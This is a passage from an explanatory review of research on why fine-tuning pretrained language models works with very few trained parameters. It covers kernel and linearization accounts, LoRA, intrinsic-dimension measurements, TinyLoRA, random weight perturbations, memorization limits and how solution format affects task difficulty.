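The main experiments compare fine-tuned RoBERTa-base models with kernel classifiers that use the pretrained model's gradients. They cover 14 tasks, including sentiment, topic, entailment and paraphrase, with 16 or 64 labelled examples per class and five random samples of each size. The table shows percent accuracy with 64 examples per class. TREC involves classifying questions by the type of answer expected, and SNLI involves judging whether one sentence follows from another.

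| Task | Prompt, fine-tuned | Prompt, kernel | New layer, fine-tuned | New layer, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 77.7 |
| AG News | 86.8 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| RTE | 68.9 | 66.5 | 53.6 | 50.0 |
| TREC | 93.2 | 77.8 | 86.8 | 81.9 |
| SNLI | 77.3 | 65.5 | 61.9 | 50.1 |

On SST-2, the kernel classifier is within a point of fine-tuning when it uses a prompt, but 8 points behind when it uses a new classification layer. Malladi and colleagues found similar gaps on other tasks and concluded that a meaningful prompt is crucial. On AG News, however, the kernel does equally well with and without the prompt.

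By their count, the kernel consistently came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and on eight of those the training also showed kernel behaviour. Their thresholds are generous. The linear approximation had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries had to change on average by less than twice their original size, so a typical entry could nearly triple. On SST-2, the entries changed by an average of 39% with 16 examples per class and 66% with 64.

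Training consistently failed to show kernel behaviour on five tasks: TREC, SNLI, MNLI, QNLI (which asks whether a sentence answers a question) and MPQA (which asks whether a phrase is positive or negative). Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the prompts. TREC's prompt is only a colon, which gives the model no information about the task. For SNLI and MNLI, putting the label word "Maybe" between the two sentences often makes the text ungrammatical. MPQA's examples are often only one or two words long, but the prompt "It was ___" suits complete sentences better.

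Some results don't fit this explanation. Before any training, RoBERTa-base with a prompt scores close to chance on RTE, so RTE doesn't look natural, yet the kernel does almost as well as fine-tuning there. On SNLI and MNLI, the prompted model starts well above chance, but the kernel does poorly. The model's initial accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict whether the kernel will work. Malladi and colleagues consider the entailment tasks an unsolved puzzle.

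The kernel also falls further behind fine-tuning as the number of labels grows. On MRPC, the gap in F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) was 0.5 points with 16 examples per class, 3.6 with 64 and 8.5 with 512. With more labels, fine-tuning apparently changes the gradients in helpful ways that a fixed kernel does not capture. Malladi and colleagues derived a separate kernel for Adam, the usual training method for language models, but it describes only early training. They cite other work showing that no kernel can describe later Adam training when the batches are large.

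### Projecting the gradients

If fine-tuning depends only on inner products between gradients, restricting it to a random subspace should do little harm. Each step of the intrinsic-dimension method uses a random projection of the full gradient, so the kernel for training in the subspace consists of inner products between projected gradients. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random projections nearly preserve the inner products of a finite set of vectors.

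A suitably scaled random projection to d dimensions typically changes the inner product of two vectors of length 1 by between 1/√d and √2/√d. With d = 1,000, that is about 0.03 to 0.04, however many weights the network has. The projection has to preserve the inner product of every pair of examples, and the worst error tends to grow with the number of pairs. But the dimension needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples.

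Malladi and colleagues use this argument to explain LoRA. One factor of each LoRA correction starts at random values and the other at zero, so the gradient for the zero factor is a random projection of the gradient for the full weight matrix. They prove that if the rank is high enough, LoRA's kernel is close to that of full fine-tuning. On several tasks, LoRA and full fine-tuning with plain stochastic gradient descent had similar accuracy. They note that a similar analysis applies to the projections used to measure intrinsic dimension.

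The logarithmic dependence on the number of examples matches the d90 figures only roughly at best. QQP has about a hundred times as many examples as MRPC, so if both tasks needed the same accuracy in the kernel, d90 should be about 1.6 times as high on QQP. With the plain projection, it was 1.4 times as high for RoBERTa-Base, 2.4 times for RoBERTa-Large and 5 times for BERT-Base. For BERT-Large, it was lower on QQP than on MRPC.

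The argument also has a gap, because classifiers trained on the projected and full kernels can differ even when every entry of the two kernels is nearly equal. A kernel built from 774 projected numbers per example has a rank of at most 774, while the full kernel for QQP's training set could have a rank in the hundreds of thousands. The classifiers will agree if they rely mainly on a few broad patterns in the full kernel, such as one that separates matching from non-matching questions. Whether they do depends on the task and the pretrained model, and the lemma does not address it.

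The same reasoning connects the kernel to the geometric account. If the score is linear in the weights and the loss is the squared error on N examples with one output each, the loss curves in at most N directions and is flat in all the others, so a random subspace of N dimensions is almost always enough to fit the training labels. That would be 32 dimensions for the film site's 32 reviews and 3,700 for MRPC's 3,700 training pairs. The much lower measured figures suggest that only a few hundred of those 3,700 directions matter for the 90% standard.

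The kernel account explains the published d90 measurements less well than it does fine-tuning with a prompt. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a new classification layer on thousands of examples, whereas the evidence for kernel behaviour is most convincing with a good prompt and a few dozen examples. Malladi and colleagues consider their LoRA theorem meaningful only for training with a prompt and stochastic gradient descent.

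### Keeping fine-tuning close to linear

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, make the linear approximation more accurate by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is ½λ times the squared distance between the current and pretrained weights. For training with squared error and gradient descent, they prove that the penalty limits how far the weights can move from their pretrained values, however long training continues. Without it, their bound on the distance grows in proportion to training time. They also bound the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation.

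The experiments tested the penalty with LoRA on RoBERTa-base, using the usual cross-entropy loss and AdamW, which the proofs don't cover. The gap in the table is the distance between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linear approximation on SST-2.

| Penalty strength λ | Distance from pretrained weights | Gap from linear approximation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |
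| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |

A strong penalty reduces the gap, with little loss of accuracy for λ up to 10. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues suggest that good solutions exist close to the pretrained weights, where the linear approximation works better. However, the gap is smaller with no penalty than with a weak one, so it doesn't widen steadily as the penalty weakens.

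Even with the penalty, the approximation is crude. On SST-2, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 nats. For comparison, it is 0.51 nats when one model is certain of an answer and the other gives that answer a probability of 60%. These results show that people can make fine-tuning closer to linear without losing much accuracy, but they don't show that ordinary fine-tuning is linear.

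Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also use the kernel to predict how well fine-tuning will go. They calculate the kernel for 32 training examples and take its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both. When the same set of parameters was trained on each dataset, datasets with a lower condition number generally had higher accuracy, but they compared only four datasets. Within a dataset, the condition number was a poor guide to which layers to train. On Yelp reviews, it ranged from 39 to 4,167 across four choices of layers and weight matrices, while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. They attribute this partly to the choices differing in the number and kind of parameters.

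### The pretrained starting point

Both accounts take the pretrained weights as given. In the geometric account, pretraining could lower a task's intrinsic dimension by bringing the weights closer to a good solution, by making the loss flatter in most directions, or by leaving an error that lies mainly along flat directions. Neither Larsen and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues measured which of these happens when a language model learns to predict words. The kernel account requires pretraining to make the gradients of two favourable reviews more alike than those of a favourable and an unfavourable one, but does not explain why pretraining would do so.

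In the closest experiment, Larsen and colleagues trained the whole network for a few steps before choosing a subspace. This lowered the threshold, but the training used the task's own labels. RoBERTa's d90 on paraphrase and sentiment tasks, by contrast, fell while the model was only learning to fill in missing words.

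## Why pretraining lowers the dimension of tasks it never saw

Aghajanyan and colleagues left the reason for the fall in d90 to future work. Researchers have since made similar measurements on much larger models and harder tasks. Their results suggest several possible reasons, and also show that d90 can underestimate a task's dimension.

### School mathematics with 13 trained numbers

GSM8K is a set of school math word problems, about 7,500 of them for training. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it, a model with 7 billion parameters that had already been trained to follow instructions. The model writes four answers to each problem, a program checks the final number in each, and training makes the correct answers more probable. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters, which take up 26 bytes, and to 95% with 120.

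Their method, TinyLoRA, does not search a random subspace of all the weights. Any weight matrix is a sum of components, each of which responds to one direction in the input and writes to one direction in the output, with a certain strength. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest components of each matrix and only lets training recombine them:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

V and U hold the input and output directions, Σ holds their strengths, and each P is a fixed 2 × 2 table of random numbers. Training sets only v₁ to v_u, which many matrices share. The 13 numbers act along the directions already strongest in the pretrained model, so the count is not comparable with a d90 from a random projection.

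Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce written solutions, did much worse at this size, reaching 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. It needed 100 to 1,000 times as many numbers to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that written solutions contain a lot of incidental wording, and that supervised training uses capacity to learn all of it. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per answer, or at most 90,000 bits for three passes over the data with four answers per problem. So the 13 numbers measure how hard it is to make the model prefer some of its own answers to others.

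An optimiser that uses no gradients can also find such settings. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) trained eight numbers or fewer with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings already tried and uses it to pick the next one. Across ten models from four families, with up to four numbers, Bayesian optimisation matched or exceeded the gains of GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Morris and colleagues used. For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it passed GRPO's final accuracy after the model had written about 2,000 answers on average, compared with 101,000 for GRPO. If each answer is scored only as right or wrong, 2,000 scores contain at most 2,000 bits of information.

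The results may depend partly on the choice of model. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have been pretrained on similar problems. They also tested only mathematics.

### A flaw in d90

Morris and colleagues give the 7-billion-parameter model's starting accuracy as 76%, but one of their tables lists it as 88.2%, rising to 91.7% after full training. That table gives 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model. Its untrained and fully trained scores come from another study, so different prompts or scoring might explain the discrepancy.

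With the table's figures, d90 breaks down. The standard is 90% of 91.7%, which is 82.5%, and the untrained model already exceeds it. The d90 of GSM8K is therefore zero, although training does improve the model. A better standard is the share of the improvement that a restricted run recovers:

(restricted score − untrained score) / (fully trained score − untrained score).

The next table applies both standards to the average score on six mathematics tests, most of them much harder than GSM8K. The last two columns give the smallest number of trained parameters that met each standard, among the sizes Morris and colleagues tried.

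| Model | Untrained score | Fully trained score | For 90% of the score | For 90% of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 48.0 | 252 | 129,024 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 55.2 | 13 | 392 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 59.5 | 100,352 | more than 100,352 |

For the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, the stricter standard raises the figure from 13 to 392. The stricter standard also gives noisier results. The 3-billion-parameter model came within 0.4 points of it with only 504 numbers, and solving one more problem on the smallest test, which has 30, would raise the average by about 0.6 points.

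The 2020 measurements are less exposed to this flaw, because a new classification layer starts with arbitrary outputs.

### Random changes to the weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, dispensed with training altogether. They added a small random number to every weight of a pretrained model and checked whether the model got better at a task. Their measure, solution density, is the probability that such a change raises the score s by at least a margin m:

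δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where θ is the pretrained weights and ε is random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight in their main measurements. Within the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density rose steadily with size.

They then used this to adapt a model. On GSM8K, they made 3,000 randomly changed copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, kept the 50 that did best on training problems and let them vote on each answer. Accuracy reached 86.7%. Of the gain, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. Voting accounts for some of the gain, since one changed copy does substantially worse than 50 voting together. In another experiment, voting alone raised a conventionally tuned 0.5-billion-parameter model from 42.6% to 61.2%.

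The whole adaptation is a choice of 50 random seeds out of 3,000, which takes about 363 bits to record. That is of the same order as the 208 bits in 13 numbers of 16 bits each, although those numbers were found by searching with a reward signal and the seeds only by guessing.

If the score changes roughly linearly near the pretrained weights, half of all random changes to the weights raise it and half lower it, and the effects follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the effects is 2.5 points, 2.3% of the changes gain at least 5 points. If it is 5 points, 16% do. Solution density, the share of random changes that gain at least a given margin, therefore mainly reflects how steeply the score slopes around the pretrained weights.

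Measurements in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) fit this interpretation. An evolution strategy repeatedly makes randomly changed copies of a parent model, scores them, and moves the parent by a weighted average of the changes. Dailey and colleagues used 30 copies at a time to tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, a task of reaching a target number by arithmetic. At first, many copies beat the parent. Larger changes to the untuned model hardly affected the copies' average score but increased the spread of scores in proportion, as they would on a slope. Partway through tuning, every copy was worse than its parent, but the parent kept improving because the copies' relative scores still showed which directions were better.

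So a high density of better copies nearby means that the task score still has a slope there, and the density does not last because tuning uses up that slope. Dailey and colleagues saw the same thing happen in a small image network that started from random weights, so finding some better copies nearby does not require pretraining. Large pretrained models differ in how much a small random change can improve the score. When Gan and Isola applied their method to language models without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero.

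### Selecting an ability or learning one

The simplest explanation for a low dimension is that the pretrained model can already do the task, and tuning only makes it do so reliably. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed for GSM8K is already in the weights and that only the style has to change, for instance towards longer answers. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, similarly propose that LoRA quickly adapts a model to the format of reasoning and largely preserves its knowledge. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with LoRA and reinforcement learning, and it scored 43.3% on a 30-problem competition exam, against 23.3% for the model they started from. However, LoRA could also have produced this gain by teaching the model something new.

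The gains from random changes are better evidence, because a random change contains no information about arithmetic. The 50 chosen copies must have solved the extra problems with abilities the weights already nearly had, because selecting the copies supplied only a few hundred bits, far too few to specify a method for solving word problems from scratch.

*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) reports a more surprising case, in which the task is to follow chains of assignments such as B = A through a short program. Qwen3-8B answered 15.5% correctly on 24-line programs, and 99.0% with a LoRA correction at a single layer, trained on programs of up to 20 lines. A separate correction, trained only on code-style programs of up to five lines, raised accuracy on the same puzzles in English ("B means the same as A") from 0% to 94%. Since that training included no English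 versions, the model must already have been able to read such sentences. Its score before training was therefore a poor measure of how close it was to solving the task. The correction may still have taught a general procedure for following chains, which the rest of the network then applied to English.

### New facts and arbitrary labels

If tuning mostly selects among abilities the model already has, it should be hard to teach a model something it could not have worked out. Random data are the clearest test. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained LoRA corrections to reproduce random sequences of 64 tokens. A model with no information about a sequence needs 704 bits on average to encode it, so any reduction after training is information that the training stored.

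On a 2.2-million-parameter model, LoRA stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained number, depending on its rank and position, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Rank-1 corrections to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per number. At these rates, storing a random eight-digit account number for each of 1,000 reviewers in the film site's model would take about 7,800 to 13,300 trained numbers. Thirteen 16-bit numbers could hold at most seven account numbers.

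Pretraining did not reduce the number of trained parameters needed. Tan and colleagues attached the same rank-16 correction to a pretrained network and to one with random weights, and let training also adjust the overall scale of the outputs. The correction stored 2.96 bits per trained parameter on the pretrained network and 3.23 on the random one. They suggest that training first has to override the pretrained network's confident predictions about language. The comparison used only the 2.2-million-parameter architecture, but the result is consistent with the idea that pretraining shortens the description of a task only where the task shares something with the corpus.

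The same study planted secret codes in the training data of a Qwen2.5 model to distinguish learning new information from selecting answers the model can already produce. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of that in eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none, because it can only reinforce answers that the model happens to write, and the model never wrote a correct eight-digit code. On three-digit addition, where the model was right 77% of the time before training, both methods reached about 94%, but supervised training stored about three times as much information specific to its examples as GRPO did. The very low dimensions under reinforcement learning thus come from a kind of training that has almost no way to teach an unknown fact.

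Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, found the same limit with data closer to ordinary knowledge. They taught 8-billion-parameter models an invented phone book and a list of false statements, such as that Paris is in Italy. At a given rank, recall fell as the number of items grew, but it fell later at higher ranks. A phone book has no rule that a few numbers could capture, so the dimension of memorizing it grows with its length. On the paraphrase tasks, by contrast, d90 did not grow in proportion to the number of examples.

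Counting trained numbers is also an imperfect way to compare tasks, because the amount of information each number stores depends on which part of the model is trained. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, a correction of about 37,000 numbers stored 2.0 bits per number when it changed the matrices that compute attention and 3.1 when it changed the other layers. Trained prompt vectors with about as many numbers stored 0.19 bits per number.

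### The same problems in another form

Low dimensions may also simply reflect easy tasks. Many of the early measurements used two-way choices about pairs of sentences, and GSM8K is easy for current models. Prasad and colleagues show that difficulty depends on the form of the solutions as well as on the problems. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on the same GSM8K questions with different forms of solution, and counted how many LoRA parameters were needed with each form to reach the same accuracy on the training problems.

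| Form of the training solutions | LoRA parameters needed (millions) | Accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 5,246 | 14.9 |
| Explanation of one or two sentences | 3.9 | 59.0 |
| The same, plus two irrelevant steps | 533 | 50.1 |
| Full explanation by a larger Gemma model | 2.1 | 67.5 |
| Program that a computer then runs | 1.5 | 62.8 |

The answer-only figure exceeds the model's own parameter count because a full-rank LoRA correction consists of two large matrices. With that many parameters and such poor accuracy on new problems, the model was probably memorising answers. Two irrelevant steps raised the number of parameters needed more than a hundredfold.

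So the dimension of GSM8K depends on how the solutions are written, even for one model. A model pretrained on text can already nearly predict each step of a step-by-step solution, so fine-tuning has little left to add. The pretrained model's perplexity on the solutions supports this. It was 91 for bare answers and 1.8 for full explanations, and forms with lower perplexity generally gave better accuracy after fine-tuning. Perplexity doesn't fully explain the dimension, though. Explanations with four irrelevant steps had a perplexity of 3.1, close to the 2.7 of short explanations without them, but needed about 700 times as many parameters.

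Some tasks with a low starting score also need only small changes to the weights, which suggests that easiness is not the full explanation. Chains of assignments are one example. Later versions of SmolLM also learned the maze problems described earlier better, even though the corpus contained none. For such tasks, the starting score is a poor predictor of how far the pretrained weights are from a solution.

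### Larger models

Perhaps larger models have more good solutions nearby. Morris and colleagues found that, within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to come within 5% of their fully trained score. But larger models also start closer to that score, which alone lowers the requirement. On the six-test average, recovering 90% of the improvement took 129,024 numbers for the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model and 392 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Recovering 80% took 252 and 196, so the two models barely differed.

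Gan and Isola's method did not improve a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters, helped slightly at 0.5 billion and began to work well at around 1.5 billion. Beyond that, its advantage shrank as the untuned models improved. Size might matter because extra weights add directions in which the weights can move without any important effect, or because larger models learn more from their text.

There is good evidence that harmless directions exist. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tuned Qwen3-4B on Countdown. GRPO raised its accuracy from 20.5% to 74.5%, and an evolution strategy raised it to 75.1%. The evolution strategy moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO did, in an almost perpendicular direction, yet models on the straight line between the two solutions worked about as well as either.

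The two methods may still have found the same solution. If the evolution strategy had made exactly GRPO's change plus an irrelevant change 87 times as long, the two updates would be nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.01. Dailey and colleagues estimate that each of their updates moves about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. Large models evidently tolerate very large changes that are irrelevant to the task. On the geometric account, this tolerance is why a small random subspace can reach the low-loss region.

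Size alone cannot explain the results, because Llama and Qwen models of similar size differ so much. Size also helps more with some tasks than others. When Back and colleagues used LoRA corrections to teach Qwen3 models the contents of recent research papers, larger models did better from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and from 8 to 14 billion, but hardly any better from 1.7 to 8 billion.

### Directions that tasks share

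Pretraining might also lower the dimension by making a few directions in the weights influential, so that many tasks can use them. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) study how this could work in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, using a very simple network where the effective weight on each input is a product of trained weights. They prove that fine-tuning can need less data when pretraining has already singled out inputs that matter for the new task.

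The product ab of two weights shows why. A step of gradient descent changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a with the same constant, so ab changes in proportion to a² + b². That sum is 2 when a = b = 1 and 0.0002 when a = b = 0.01, so the same training signal changes the first product 10,000 times as fast. When the network trains on the new labels, the large weights that pretraining gave to some inputs change quickly and the other weights barely change, without anyone specifying which inputs to use. The saving depends on the new task needing some of the inputs that pretraining gave large weights.

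In *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied real networks, looking at the strongest components of each weight matrix, the same kind that TinyLoRA uses. Fine-tuning hardly rotated the directions of these components. Replacing the 30 leading directions in a BERT model tuned for one task with those from a model tuned for another did little harm, whereas random directions ruined its performance. The leading directions gradually settled during pretraining, and they changed less during training on a new task in models pretrained on more data.

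Yu and colleagues also give a more mundane explanation for much of this stability. Fine-tuning changes the weights very little compared with their size, so two tuned models both keep nearly the same leading directions as the original, and swapping those directions between them does no harm. In a more informative experiment, they froze all the directions and trained only the coefficients that combine the leading ones. This did about as well on the GLUE tasks as other parameter-efficient methods while training 0.2% of the parameters, which is still roughly a thousand times the share that QQP needed in RoBERTa-Large.

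However, the weights a model depends on most are bad ones to change, and a useful direction usually spreads over a whole matrix. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports experiments on the OLMo models, in which deleting a handful of individual weights wrecks the predictions. Training only the 4,096 largest weights of the 1-billion-parameter version lowered accuracy on a four-choice science test from 60.7% to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random positions in the same layers raised it from 60.7% to 64.2%.

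Gan and Isola's results seem to contradict the idea of shared directions. Their random changes produced specialized copies of the model. A copy that improved at chemistry often got worse at mathematics, and this divergence grew with model size. If scores change roughly linearly, the correlation between two tasks' scores across random copies equals the cosine of the angle between their gradients, so low correlations mean that the gradients are nearly perpendicular. Noise in the test scores would also lower the correlations. In support of shared directions, Zhang and colleagues' subspace from seven other tasks worked far better on MRPC than a random one.

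The two findings are compatible if pretraining supplies a common set of strong components and each task needs its own combination of them. TinyLoRA's design fits this explanation, since every update reuses the same few components of each matrix and training changes only how they are mixed. Zhang and colleagues' seven tasks also all involved language understanding, so they presumably need more similar combinations than chemistry and mathematics do.
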